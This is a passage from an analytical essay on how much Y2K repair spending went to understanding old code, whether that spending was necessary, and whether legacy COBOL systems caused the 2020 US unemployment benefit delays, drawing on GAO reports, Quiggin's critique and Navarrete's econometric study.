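It is still an estimate, and it is unclear from the footnote whether the hours included testing. If they did, and testing took Rubin's 60 percent, about 17 of the 29 hours went to testing and 12 to everything else. The COBOL programs were only part of the railway's software. eWeek later reported that Union Pacific ran on 11 million lines of assembler, a language much closer to machine instructions than COBOL.

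Nobody estimated how long the original programmers would have needed, which is the most important gap for the question of recovery cost. Those programmers might have saved days of work by remembering which of the 7,000 programs had no dates in them, but they would still have had to read or scan most of the rest.

### Estimates that kept rising

An organisation that understands its software should be able to predict roughly what a well-defined change will cost, but many could not do this for Y2K repairs. In early 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published old and new estimates from ten companies.

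| Company | Earlier estimate (millions) | New estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $300 | $900 |
| General Motors | $400–500 | $890 |
| Merrill Lynch | $375 | $560 |
| Chase Manhattan | $300 | $363 |
| Bankers Trust | $180–230 | $220–260 |
| Aetna | $139 | $195 |
| Sears | $63 | $143 |
| Xerox | $116 | $135 |
| Cendant | $25 | $53 |
| McDonald's | $8 | $30 |

The ten estimates rose from a total of about $2.0 billion to about $3.5 billion, counting each range at its midpoint. One possible reason is that the companies learned what their software contained only when they began to examine it. QSM gave this some support in 1997, when it wrote that many companies had no organised record of their programs and no procedure for retiring unused ones.

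Rising pay is another possible explanation, since QSM also reported that qualified people were scarce and salaries were going up. It could account for Xerox's increase of 16 percent or Chase's 21 percent, but wages did not triple, as AT&T's estimate did. A wider scope is harder to rule out, because a company might first have budgeted for its mainframe programs and later added telephones, factory equipment, suppliers and emergency plans. The committee doesn't give the reasons for the increases or the dates of the earlier estimates, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right. Not every estimate kept rising. Nine months later, Brown and Campbell put General Motors' reported spending at $600 million.

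The Army expected to spend about $429 million on Y2K repair, but GAO found that it had used Gartner's formula for more than half of the systems in that estimate, according to Route Fifty's *GAO: Army needs to improve its 2000 program*. The formula requires only a count of lines of code, priced at $1.10 each for information systems and $8 for weapons. For one system at the Army's logistics support centre, its figure was almost 50 percent lower than an estimate based on data from the assessment phase, when people had examined the system.

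The Army Materiel Command, which owned about 93 percent of the systems that still needed repair, had left 328 of its 505 systems out of the estimate. Nextgov's *GAO targets Army's Year 2000 effort* (1998) gives the number as 382, so one of the two reports probably transposed the digits. The omitted share is 65 percent on the first count and 76 percent on the second. The auditors told the Army in GAO's *Defense Computers* (1998) to base its estimates on a full inventory and completed assessments.

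The other services had similar trouble. The Navy had no complete database of the systems it had to repair, and GAO called the Navy's $421 million estimate unreliable, according to Route Fifty's *Navy needs cohesive strategy for year 2000 fixes, GAO report says* (1998). GAO also criticised the Air Force for being unable to identify how its computers exchanged data with those of other services, according to Nextgov's *Air Force's costs soar skyward* (1998).

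These findings show that the people in charge knew too little about their systems, but not necessarily that anyone had stopped understanding the code. The programmers who maintained one of the Army's omitted systems may have known it thoroughly even though headquarters had no cost for it on file. The Air Force's problem is closer to lost understanding, because knowing what a change will affect includes knowing who else uses the data. But perhaps nobody had ever had a complete list of those connections. In that case, the Air Force was paying to acquire the knowledge for the first time rather than to replace what was lost when staff left.

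The federal total grew fastest of all, from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, and the reasons for this increase are on record. Walker's testimony to the U.S. Senate drew on requests for emergency funds from 39 civilian agencies and the District of Columbia. Twenty-four organisations cited new requirements for public outreach or independent checks of their work, 23 cited decisions to replace personal computers and network equipment, and 25 said that work already under way had become more expensive. Some had also received less in their regular budgets than they requested and used the emergency money to make up the difference, even when part of the original request was unrelated to Y2K.

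The Department of Health and Human Services had one of the largest increases, from $91 million to $1.1 billion. About $311 million of the increase, or 30 percent, was for emergencies at the agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The agency would need that money only if its systems or those of its partners failed. So a good part of the federal increase came from a broader scope of work. Some of the rest may reflect what programmers discovered in the code, but the testimony includes no figure for this.

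### How much was recovery cost?

Gartner's guideline allowed at most about a quarter of the effort for awareness and assessment, and testing was supposed to take another 50 to 60 percent. These planning figures put a rough upper bound of 75 to 85 percent on the share of a typical repair project's cost that went to finding out what the code did.

That percentage does not apply to the whole $100 billion, which also includes contingency plans and new computers, including some that organisations would have bought a year or two later anyway. In Jones's estimate, software repair was only a quarter of the total. No comparable breakdown exists for the Commerce figure, so the upper bound cannot be turned into a reliable dollar amount.

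The true share must also be well below the upper bound. How far below depends on how much of the searching and testing a team that fully understood the code could have avoided. Suppose $25 of every $100 spent on a repair project went on finding the dates, $55 on testing and $20 on everything else. These are the recovery costs under three assumptions:

| Share of the search a knowledgeable team would avoid | Share of the testing it would avoid | Recovery cost per $100 |
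|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $18.00 |
| 80% | 10% | $25.50 |
| 80% | 50% | $47.50 |

The percentages in the first two columns are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured them. The low figure for testing looks more realistic. A tester who knows a program well may know where to look, but a bank that has changed thousands of programs still has to run them together, with the clock set forward, before relying on them. The figure for the search is harder to judge, because knowing the system helps a lot with odd date fields but much less with the volume of code. Finding out what the code did probably accounted for roughly a fifth or a quarter of the cost of repairing software, though half is possible.

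A lower bound would need different evidence. The obvious test would compare two similar systems, one repaired by the people who wrote it and the other by people who had inherited it, with separate records of the hours spent searching, editing and testing. None of the estimates above rests on such a comparison. ADTmag's figures are even compatible with no extra testing, since Y2K projects were expected to spend no larger a share on testing than other maintenance projects did.

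At least some of the money spent on Y2K repair paid for finding out what the code did. Organisations without a list of their programs had to make one before they could repair anything, and those that had lost an earlier list were paying to replace it. But the published estimates do not give the cost of these lists separately.

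## Was the Y2K spending necessary?

Finding and repairing dates in code was worth the money only if leaving the code alone would have cost organisations more. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but that could be because the repairs worked or because few systems had needed them.

### What went wrong at the rollover

In May 1997, the White House budget office reported that 21 percent of the mission-critical systems at the 24 main federal departments and agencies could handle dates from 2000 on. By December 1999 its figure was 99.9 percent, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), GAO's review of lessons from the repairs. These figures count systems declared ready, and nobody knows how many of them would have failed without the work.

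Probably the most serious federal failure was at a ground station that processed data from a military intelligence satellite. It stopped working shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, and the Defense Department relied on backup procedures until the station was fully running again on 3 January. An air-traffic system that warns of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can endanger aircraft near the ground, also failed at eight sites. Technicians took between 5 minutes and 2 hours 12 minutes to restart it, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO's testimony to Congress that January (Willemssen, 2000). The system had no backup, so the failure could have disrupted flights if the weather had been severe.

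Programmers had expected some of the types of failure that occurred. Louisiana's system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, did not recognise 29 February as a valid date and was down for about ten hours. At the Oak Ridge nuclear facility, one part of the system that tracks nuclear material began to put four-digit years in its file identifiers, but the transfer software was still written for two-digit years. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape until they corrected the fault.

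Failures at organisations that had not made repairs are more useful for judging the spending. More than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms had not upgraded their card-processing software, although the vendor said it had warned them in February 1999. The software produced over 470,000 duplicate transactions in the first days of January. The card companies refused to settle payments for these merchants until they upgraded, and over 5,800 had upgraded by 19 January.

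Similarly, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims for treatment dated 1900 or 2099 by mid-February, mostly from health care providers that had not upgraded. Guam did not replace its systems for food stamps and five other programmes in time, so its staff processed the cases by hand. A power station in Kazakhstan had no money for replacements, so it switched one process to manual control, with 250 devices to look after at every power unit.

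So unrepaired software did fail, and people could usually cope with the failure for a few days or weeks.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin wrote sceptical newspaper articles about Y2K in 1999 and set out his full argument in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He accepts that Y2K work prevented some fairly minor problems, but concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K compliance was wasted.

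His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems, which most people who wanted a serious effort thought it did not do very thoroughly. That November, a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Eastern Europe and the poorer countries ignored the problem almost entirely. None of these places showed any sign of serious trouble when the date changed. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* also lists Russia, China and small African nations as having spent little and had few problems. Small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened in January with few difficulties.

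Quiggin thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Accounting programs work with fiscal years, and many organisations had already started fiscal 2000. *An echo of Y2K*, which he wrote as John Q (2009), gives April and July 1999 as common starting dates, well before these organisations had finished their repairs. Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which would leave almost twice as many for 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

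That calculation is too simple, because organisations had good reason to start with the programs that used dates furthest in the future. The lack of trouble in 1999 may therefore partly reflect repairs they had already made. But Quiggin points out that some of these organisations were poorly prepared, and the lack of trouble should at least have led people to expect fewer problems in January 2000.

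Quiggin explains the overspending by managers' incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame if something failed. One who repaired everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing failed he could credit the repairs. The threat of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, particularly in the United States, and Quiggin thinks it helps to explain why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries. If he is right, some of the spending was for protection from blame, and organisations would have spent that money even if all their original programmers had stayed.

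Governments did little to check afterwards whether the money had been well spent. Australia officially estimated its national spending at A$12 billion, but its final report was only 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

### Why low spenders had so little trouble

Quiggin's comparison between countries relies on examples, and he gives no figures for what Italy spent or how many failures it had. Information from abroad was also limited. Willemssen explains that US embassies reported mainly on whether services such as power and telephones were working. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations had set up, relied on what countries chose to report and concentrated on failures that reduced a service. If a company in Milan had sent out wrong invoices for a week, probably neither the embassies nor the center would have recorded it.

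One explanation for why low spenders fared well is that they used work others had already paid for. The Senate's final report on Y2K, which GAO cites, found that companies and countries that started late gained enormously from the experience of others. *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages* (Jones, 2000) reports that software companies published the Y2K status of their products on their websites, and that repair teams emailed each other lists of faults and possible solutions. Jones estimates that by early 1999 at least 500 major websites held a million pages of Y2K information. He thinks problems might have been ten times as common without the internet, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement. He had also published one of the highest cost forecasts, so he had a reason to look for an explanation other than exaggeration.

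Quiggin replies that borrowed information would not have helped much if, as officials claimed, somebody had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't wait for others to do the work, as Italy did. Both points are fair, but the value of a shared fault list depends on the software. An Italian shop could look up on a website which version of a commercial accounting package needed an upgrade, but an Italian bank couldn't look up there that a field called FIELD-7 in its own COBOL program held a hiring date. Borrowing is therefore a better explanation for the good fortune of small firms, which mostly bought their software, than for that of large organisations that had written their own.

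Dependence on computers is another possible explanation. The United States had close to half of the world's computer capacity, according to a presidential commission that Willemssen cites, so it had more to lose. Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He adds that countries with a lot of old mainframe code should have had the worst problems. This is a strong objection, although he offers no evidence of how much old code Italy had.

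Many failures also escaped notice because staff repaired them quickly. The final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion cites surveys from before the rollover in which over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches. The public had heard of almost none of them. The council suggested that such unnoticed repairs were one reason so few small businesses seemed to have problems. Quiggin argues that if small businesses could repair their faults before anyone noticed, they did not need to look for them in advance.

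The sceptics' evidence is weakest for the systems that cost the most to understand. Large American owners of old mainframe programs mostly repaired them, and even Italy worked on its critical systems. Hardly any large, old, critical systems were left alone, so there is little to compare the repaired ones with.

### When it is cheaper to wait

Quiggin's alternative was "fix on failure", leaving a program alone until it goes wrong and then repairing it. Organisations deal with most software faults this way. It's cheaper when few programs are likely to fail, the failures are easy to notice, and somebody can repair them before they do much harm. The card-processing fault roughly meets these conditions, although the merchants' delay also caused work for the card companies and their customers.

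The choice is harder for an organisation that can't tell which faults are dangerous. Suppose a company has 100 programs, and it costs $2,000 to check each one in advance and make any repair it needs. Five have date faults. Four of the faults are minor, such as a wrong date on a printed report, and each costs $8,000 to fix after it appears. The fifth puts wrong ages into the pension records, and correcting the damage costs $1 million.

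| What the company does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Checks all 100 programs in advance | $200,000 |
| Waits for all five faults to appear | $1,032,000 |
| Checks the pension program and waits for the other four faults | $34,000 |

The $34,000 plan is by far the cheapest, but the company can choose it only if somebody knows that the pension program is the dangerous one. Otherwise, the safe course is to check everything, which costs $166,000 more.

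Now suppose the fifth fault is also a nuisance. Waiting would have cost $40,000, so in hindsight the $200,000 check looks like a waste. But the company didn't know this when it had to decide. If it thought there was more than about a 16 percent chance that one of the faults would cost $1 million, checking everything was the better choice. Similarly, even if most Y2K faults were harmless, companies may have spent part of the money because they couldn't tell in advance which ones were.

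Quiggin argues that organisations could have sorted their systems by importance without understanding all the code. He would have repaired the mission-critical ones vigorously and watched the rest. This is sensible up to a point, since managers know that some tasks, such as paying pensions, matter more than others. But an apparently minor program may supply data to an important one. The Defense Department had to trace how information moved during its main missions, a method it called "thin line" analysis, to identify all the systems that each mission depended on.

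Quiggin's exception also seems too narrow. He would exempt only a few critical systems from fix on failure, such as an aircraft's navigation system, because they must respond continuously. A pension program that runs overnight would not qualify. Yet if that program stores −65 as 65, nothing visibly fails to prompt a repair. Most of the faults reported in January 2000 were easy to notice, which partly supports Quiggin, but faults that were hard to notice were also the least likely to be reported.

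Waiting for a program to fail is also riskier when nobody understands it, because people then have to learn how it works while it is failing. A programmer who knew a payroll system well might have fixed it overnight, but her successor might still have been looking for the fault on payday.

Quiggin is probably right about small firms and much ordinary equipment. In a blog post, *The misallocation of scepticism* (John Q, 2006), he conceded that some of the money bought useful new computers, but thought organisations had scrapped a lot of valuable equipment too early. For large record systems that few people understood, the possible damage was much greater, and the evidence is too thin to call the repairs wasteful.

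### Did the two-digit year pay for itself?

Storing years as two digits instead of four may have been worthwhile even if the repairs were necessary. Kappelman and Scott argued in the mid-1990s that it had saved organisations more than the repairs would cost. *The Millenium Muddle* (Zarowin, 1997) summarised the estimate for accountants, many of whose clients faced repair bills.

The storage saved by writing years with two digits depended on how much of an organisation's data consisted of dates. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) puts the share at up to 3 percent in the early years. Two more digits would have made a six-digit date a third longer, so leaving them out saved up to about 1 percent of storage, or 10 megabytes in every gigabyte. Leasing one megabyte of disk storage cost about $175 a month in 1963 and less than 10 cents by the late 1990s.

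Kappelman and Scott calculated that the 1 percent had saved between $1.2 million and $2 million per gigabyte since 1963, in 1995 dollars, depending on how quickly an organisation upgraded its equipment. They then assumed the money would have earned 10 percent a year in other uses, which raised the gain to between $16 million and $24 million per gigabyte. They compared this with a repair bill of $10 million to $50 million per organisation. One organisation, assuming it had stored an average of 10 gigabytes from 1963 to 1992, estimated its savings at over $100 million.

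The result depends heavily on the 10 percent return. Without it, the saving on 10 gigabytes would have been between $12 million and $20 million, which is near the low end of the range for repairs. The average of 10 gigabytes is also doubtful, because most of the saving per gigabyte came in the early years, when storage was expensive and organisations had little of it. At the 1963 price, leasing 10 gigabytes of disk would have cost $21 million a year, so it's hard to believe that the organisation had anything like that much. By 1983, when large organisations did have a lot of data, a megabyte cost just under $22 a year in 1995 dollars, and the saving on each gigabyte was only about $220 a year.

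The estimate is therefore probably too high for most organisations. But using two-digit years could have been reasonable in the 1960s even if the savings didn't cover the full cost of the repair thirty years later, and Thomas (2017) calls it a sensible decision for that period.

Keeping two-digit years for so long is harder to defend. IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes introduced in 1964, had enough capacity for four-digit years. According to Invention & Technology, IBM was then losing customers to a cheaper Honeywell machine that could run programs written for IBM's older 1401. IBM responded by making the new mainframes run the old programs too, including their two-digit years. This was good business, and it kept the format in use for another generation.

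Zarowin writes that most COBOL code for old mainframes was poorly documented. Neither expensive storage nor competition with Honeywell explains this. A source code comment such as "this field holds a hiring date" takes up no space in the data files and isn't part of the running program. Leaving it out saved the programmer a minute or so. An organisation could have had all the savings from two-digit years and still kept a list of where they were, which would have made the later search much cheaper.

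### What happened to the inventories

Federal agencies eventually made lists of their systems. The chair of the President's Council told GAO that no agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K, which suggests that the agencies were not replacing lost lists.

GAO's September 2000 review credits the repair programme with producing the inventories and describes several that agencies valued. The Environmental Protection Agency could see for the first time which hardware, software and licences each of its offices had. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had recorded how its systems were connected to each other and to outside partners' systems, and had already used the records for several other projects. Some agencies also kept material that would make later changes safer, such as the State Department's procedures for approving and recording software changes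 and the test plans it expected to reuse.

It is unclear whether the agencies kept their inventories up to date. GAO published its review less than nine months after the rollover, which was too early to tell. It also relied partly on the agencies' own accounts of their work, which it did not verify. An inventory goes out of date whenever somebody installs a new system or changes a connection, so it needs staff and a budget long after the deadline. But Quiggin notes that Y2K programmes planned to last for years closed within months of the date change.

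The experienced programmers were also a temporary gain. The government had let agencies rehire retired staff for the repairs without the usual reduction in their pay or military pensions. Their knowledge of the old code would be lost again when they left, unless somebody had written it down.

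## Did old COBOL code cause the unemployment benefit delays of 2020?

Twenty years after the Y2K repairs, American governments were again looking for retired COBOL programmers. The federal government declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020, businesses closed, and the people they laid off applied for unemployment insurance (UI), which pays benefits to people who lose their jobs. Each state runs its own UI programme under federal rules, with its own computer system. Workers filed 16.8 million claims between 15 March and 4 April, according to The Verge's *Unemployment checks are being held up by a coding language*. That is an average of 5.6 million a week. The highest weekly figure before the pandemic was 695,000, according to economist Michael Navarrete's *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2026).

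New Jersey's weekly claims rose from 7,910 at the beginning of March 2020 to more than 200,000 at the end, according to *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (Evermore, 2023), a report for Rutgers University. On 4 April, Governor Phil Murphy said at a briefing that the state needed people with COBOL skills as well as health workers. Colorado told The Verge that only one full-time programmer had looked after its COBOL system before the pandemic, and Rhode Island said it had three.

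Reports from the time don't support the popular explanation that benefits were delayed because nobody understood the old code any more. Larson (2026), in the *WIRED* column *Don't Inhale*, still writes that New Jersey had run out of COBOL developers. But WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* reported that the state's technology office said it had employees who knew COBOL and were keeping the system running. Michigan Public's *'COBOL Cowboys' Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems* (2020) reported that 3,000 people had offered to help by 22 April, and that officials said they had enough COBOL staff. That July, a government software contractor wrote in Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) that New Jersey had not hired any COBOL developers in the end.

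### Where a claim could get stuck

A claim could get stuck on the website or phone line, in the mainframe, in a program that did not yet contain the new rules, or while waiting for a person to review it. Lost understanding of the code matters more in some of these places than in others.

Peter Cassidy lost his job at a small Colorado airport on 17 March. He filled in the online form the next morning, but got an error message when he submitted it because too many people were using the system. He tried for three days, once at 3 a.m., and then filed by phone. In other states, the phone lines were overloaded too. Kansas's governor said the state received 877,000 calls in one day, Christopher Booker reported for PBS.

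An unemployment insurance website usually collects the applicant's answers and passes them to an older program on a mainframe. Bill Hinshaw, who runs COBOL Cowboys, a network of about 350 mostly older freelance programmers, was in contact with New Jersey early in the crisis. He said in *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* (Communications of the ACM) that the mainframe had processed every claim that reached it and that the website had failed. Hinshaw makes his living from COBOL, so he has a reason to defend it. But New Jersey's chief technology officer also said the challenge was in scaling up the computer infrastructure, not in the programming language. Pennsylvania's labour department said its old mainframe, with extra capacity, was handling applications steadily, while its web portal crashed several times.

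New York responded to the same problem by launching a new application website on 60 servers, with help from Google and Verizon, and adding 1,000 people to answer phones. These fixes require little knowledge of the COBOL code behind the website beyond the format needed for applicants' answers.

The mainframe could also be too slow. Hinshaw told The Verge and PBS that New Jersey's old machines had a single processor and could not share out the work as newer ones do. This seems to conflict with his statement that every claim got through, although a slow machine may accept every claim and still fall behind. Evermore gives better evidence. Claimants have to confirm every week that they are still eligible, and New Jersey assigned each a 30-minute slot to avoid overloading the system. The state wanted to allow more time but could not do so with the old technology. More than half of the users came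 to the site on a phone, where it did not work properly, so they had to find a computer for that half-hour.

A shortage of computing power is mainly a problem of old systems and a lack of money. Lost understanding of the software would be part of the problem if a forgotten limit in the code were holding claims back, as in WHYY's hypothetical example of a system designed for no more than 5,000 claims a day. That is possible, but no state seems to have reported finding such a limit.

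A shortage of programmers should matter most when the rules change. In late March, Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief law that gave the states three UI programmes to set up. One added $600 to every weekly benefit until the end of July. Another let people draw benefits for 13 more weeks. The third, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), covered the self-employed and others whom UI normally excludes. To add such rules to an old system, a programmer has to find every calculation they affect, just as a Y2K programmer had to find every date.

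Finally, a program may reject a claim or pass it to a member of staff. New Jersey's labour commissioner said at the governor's briefing that about half of new claims went through without a person's review, the same share as before the pandemic. StateScoop's *New Jersey needs COBOL coders to fix ailing unemployment system* reported this as part of the story of an ailing system, but the unchanged share also means the program was no more likely than before to hold up a claim. At that rate, about 4,000 claims a week needed review at the beginning of March and about 100,000 at the end, so the queue would have formed even if the system had worked as intended.

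Wisconsin had a similar queue. Its system rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and the unit that reviewed them grew from 16 people to 140. Rejections rose to between 2.5 and 5 times their usual number, while the staff grew almost ninefold. Navarrete says the queue formed because the new federal programmes made each rejected claim more complicated. The time needed to train more than a hundred new reviewers may also have contributed. Navarrete took the figures from a state briefing on replacing the system, where the department had good reason to stress the system's faults.

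Some of this review work may be needed because nobody remembers the purpose of a rule that a program still uses to reject claims. But New Jersey's staff knew of a more ordinary cause, which was that the website's questions didn't always match what the older system behind it needed. An agent might have to compare up to five screens to settle one claim.

### States with COBOL and states without

Navarrete, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, made the most careful attempt to measure what the old systems cost. He found that 28 states still used COBOL in their unemployment benefit systems in 2020. The other 22 had abandoned it through modernisation, which means replacing or rewriting an old system, or moving it to newer technology. He compared the two groups before and after the emergency declaration.

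He measured spending with daily data that cover about 10 percent of US credit and debit card purchases, seasonally adjusted and compared with each state's level in January 2020. Card spending is an indirect measure of late benefits, since people spend less while they wait for money. Gelman, Orlando and Patki (2024), in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*, found that people whose UI payments came late cut their spending by about half of the missing income.

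The method is called two-way fixed effects. Suppose spending falls by 9 percentage points in COBOL states after 13 March and by 6 in the others. The pandemic hit both groups, so the method treats the 6 points as the effect of the pandemic and attributes only the extra 3 to whatever distinguishes COBOL states. The full equation is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_0 + \beta_1(\text{Post}_t \times \text{COBOL}_i) + \beta_2(\text{Post}_t \times X_i) + \gamma Z_{it} + \phi_t + \psi_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

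Here $Y_{it}$ is spending in state $i$ on day $t$. $\text{Post}_t$ is 0 before 13 March and 1 from then on, and $\text{COBOL}_i$ is 1 for the 28 COBOL states and 0 for the rest. Their product is 1 only for COBOL states during the pandemic, so its coefficient $\beta_1$, the number Navarrete wants to estimate, is the extra change in spending in those states. The fixed effect $\psi_i$ controls for permanent differences between states, and $\phi_t$ controls for anything that happened to all the states on the same day. $X_i$ is a set of pre-pandemic features of each state, such as how it voted in 2016, and $Z_{it}$ is a set of factors that changed over time, such as COVID-19 deaths. The constant $\alpha_0$ sets the starting level, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder.

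The answer depends on what the comparison allows for. Each row below keeps the adjustments of the rows above it.

| Adjustment | Extra fall in card spending in COBOL states (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| State and day only | 4.1 |
| Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote | 2.8 |
| COVID-19 cases and deaths | 2.8 |
| Five other state characteristics, including poverty and the generosity of UI | 2.6 |
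| Unemployment rate | 2.4 |

Navarrete prefers the estimate of 2.8 points. He ran the same comparison on the states' monthly reports of how long people waited for their first payment. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in the others.

He also uses the spending gap to estimate the loss in gross domestic product (GDP). He multiplies what people in COBOL states spent in 2019 on things usually bought with cards by 2.8 percent and then by 121/365, and gets a loss of at least $40 billion, about 0.3 percent of those states' GDP. The 121 days run from about 1 April to 31 July, when the $600 supplement was in force, although the study's introduction reads as if the loss were for March to December.

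The estimated GDP loss has shrunk a good deal since the first version. The 2021 abstract, copied in Slashdot's *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, gave a spending gap of 4.4 points and a loss of $181 billion in 2012 dollars. In the 2024 version, published by the Brookings Institution as *COBOLing together UI benefits*, the gap was 2.8 points and the loss was $105 billion in 2019 dollars. The gap may have narrowed because of the adjustment for voting, which makes a similar difference in the current draft. From 2024 to 2026 the gap stayed at 2.8 points, and the loss fell mainly because Navarrete counted fewer days. Scaling the $105 billion from 294 days (13 March to 31 December) to 121 days gives $43 billion. Larson's column, published at about the same time as the new draft, uses the older $105 billion figure.

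Navarrete calls the $40 billion estimate conservative because it leaves out housing, health care and several other kinds of spending. But it also counts every dollar of lost spending as a dollar of lost GDP, although some of that money would have gone to imports.

### How much of the gap was due to COBOL?

Navarrete uses COBOL as a marker for a system that a state had not modernised, and says he can't attribute the whole gap to the language. States that kept COBOL were also more likely to have a clumsy website or one that did not work on phones. Nebraska's state technology office, the Office of the CIO, argued in a blog post, *Legacy Attitudes* (2021), that the systems failed because states had neglected their upkeep for years, and that blaming COBOL or "legacy systems" was an excuse.

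The classification of the states is less of a worry. Navarrete identified 26 of the 50 from news articles, and reporters were probably more interested in a state's COBOL if its payments were late. But his results still hold when he uses the list of antiquated systems kept by the states' workforce association, which would reclassify only Alabama and Nebraska.

Politics is a bigger problem because COBOL states leaned more Democratic. Phone location data show that people there stayed at home more, so they would have spent less in restaurants even if every benefit had arrived on time. Adjusting for the 2016 presidential vote shrinks the gap by about a third, from 4.1 points to 2.8. The vote is only a rough measure of how cautious people were about the virus, so a better measure might shrink the gap further.

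Some evidence suggests that caution is not the whole explanation. Caution should have affected in-person services more than goods such as food and clothing, but the gap was 2.8 points for those services and 3.4 for goods. The richest quarter of people, who were the least likely to need benefits, show no clear gap, and it is hard to see why they would be less cautious than everyone else. However, the poorest quarter show no clear gap either, which counts against Navarrete's explanation. He suggests that the data for this group are noisier, or that people in it kept trying until they got their benefits because they needed the money for rent and food.

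The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 1.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 5.3 points. As a check, Navarrete picked 28 states at random 1,000 times and treated them as the COBOL states. The real result stood out from the random ones only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent.

It is harder to explain why the gap is so large than why it exists. Ganong and colleagues, whose work Navarrete cites, estimated that the $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7 percent. For late payments to reduce spending by 2.8 percent, they would have had to cancel out about as much spending as the entire supplement added. The measured delays look much too small for this. Depending on the adjustments, between two and four more claims in every hundred took over 70 days in COBOL states than in other states.

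Navarrete notes that his data on delays leave out the time people spent trying to file and the people who gave up. If enough people gave up, that would help explain the spending gap. In April 2020, states without COBOL made about 36 times as many first payments as in an average month of 2019, and COBOL states made about 32 times as many. Over seven months, and after adjusting for voting, he puts the difference at 2.4 times the 2019 level. He multiplies this by the 9,900 first payments that a COBOL state made in an average month of 2019, by seven months, and by 27 states (he drops Montana because its data are unreliable). The result is about 4.5 million people.

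He calls this evidence only suggestive, and the ratio is lower for states that made more first payments before the pandemic. Suppose two states each make 100,000 first payments in April 2020, but one made 2,500 a month in 2019 and the other 4,000. The first state's ratio is 40 and the second's is 25, which would look as if more people gave up in the second state, even if nobody did. COBOL states had more generous benefits before the pandemic, so they may well have been making more first payments in 2019.

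The figures on long delays are more useful because they can be compared with the average for all states. Before the pandemic, fewer than 1 percent of first payments took over 70 days. From June to December 2020, the average across all states was 18.7 percent. So in a typical COBOL state, about 20 of every 100 people getting a first payment had waited more than ten weeks. Perhaps 2 of those 20 waited that long because the state had an old system, or 4 on Navarrete's highest estimate. The other 16 to 18 would probably have waited that long in a modernised state too. Evermore told New Jersey 101.5 (2023) that no state paid benefits on time in 2020.

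Even the 2 in 20 may be slightly too many, because COBOL states had fewer long delays than the others before the pandemic. If their share of long delays rose from 0.5 to 20 percent, while other states' rose from 1.5 to 19 percent, the method would report an effect of 2 points. COBOL states would be only 1 point worse than the others, and the other point would be the advantage they had lost. Navarrete also notes that this advantage seemed to be shrinking just before the emergency, so some of the change might have happened anyway. The margin of error is probably too narrow as well, because he calculates it as if a state's delays each month were independent of those the month before, although a backlog can last for months.

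That earlier lead suggests that COBOL systems were good at paying ordinary claims in normal numbers, as one would expect when their task had not changed.

Florida had a newer system, but it still broke down. The portal crashed for hundreds of thousands of people, and the state went back to paper applications. Yet Florida began paying the $600 supplement in mid-April, Fortune (2020) reported. The state had modernised the program that calculates benefits, but its website could not handle the number of users. Minnesota, another state without COBOL, told people to file on particular days according to the last digit of their Social Security number.

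### Knowing COBOL and knowing the system

Numlock's *Dave Gershgorn on COBOL* mentions that Connecticut and four other states planned a joint effort to recruit retired COBOL programmers. IBM offered free COBOL courses and set up a web page to connect experienced programmers with state agencies. These efforts could help with a shortage of people who know the language, which is probably the easier shortage to fix. Hinshaw told NPR that COBOL isn't hard to learn. Derek Britton of Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, thinks that training programmers in COBOL is straightforward if they already know Java or C#.

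People who know a particular state's system are much harder to hire than people who know COBOL. A volunteer who had spent thirty years on a bank's COBOL could have read the instruction that divides a cannery worker's wages by 12, but would not have known about the lawsuit behind it. Colorado may have brought back a former maintainer who already knew its system. Its labour department told The Verge that it was "bringing another back" to do the pandemic programming.

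A shortage of maintainers is a different problem from maintainers not understanding the software. Colorado's one full-time programmer may have understood the whole system and still been unable to program three sets of new rules at once while keeping the old ones running. The historian Mar Hicks blames newer web front ends and thin staffing rather than COBOL. In an argument quoted by Logic magazine, Hicks says that states which cut their budgets became less willing to pay for the labour that critical systems need. The Verge reports that Congress had been cutting the states' money for modernisation for 25 years. Colorado was a month or two away from moving off COBOL when the pandemic began.

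Having few programmers makes an agency more likely to lose its understanding of a system later, because one resignation can remove all knowledge of how it works. But in the spring of 2020, a second programmer might have helped Colorado just by sharing the work.

### Changing the rules

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a particular change took a state weeks longer because the person who wrote the code had left. Such a case would be the best evidence that losing the original programmers slowed the states down. The existing evidence is more general.

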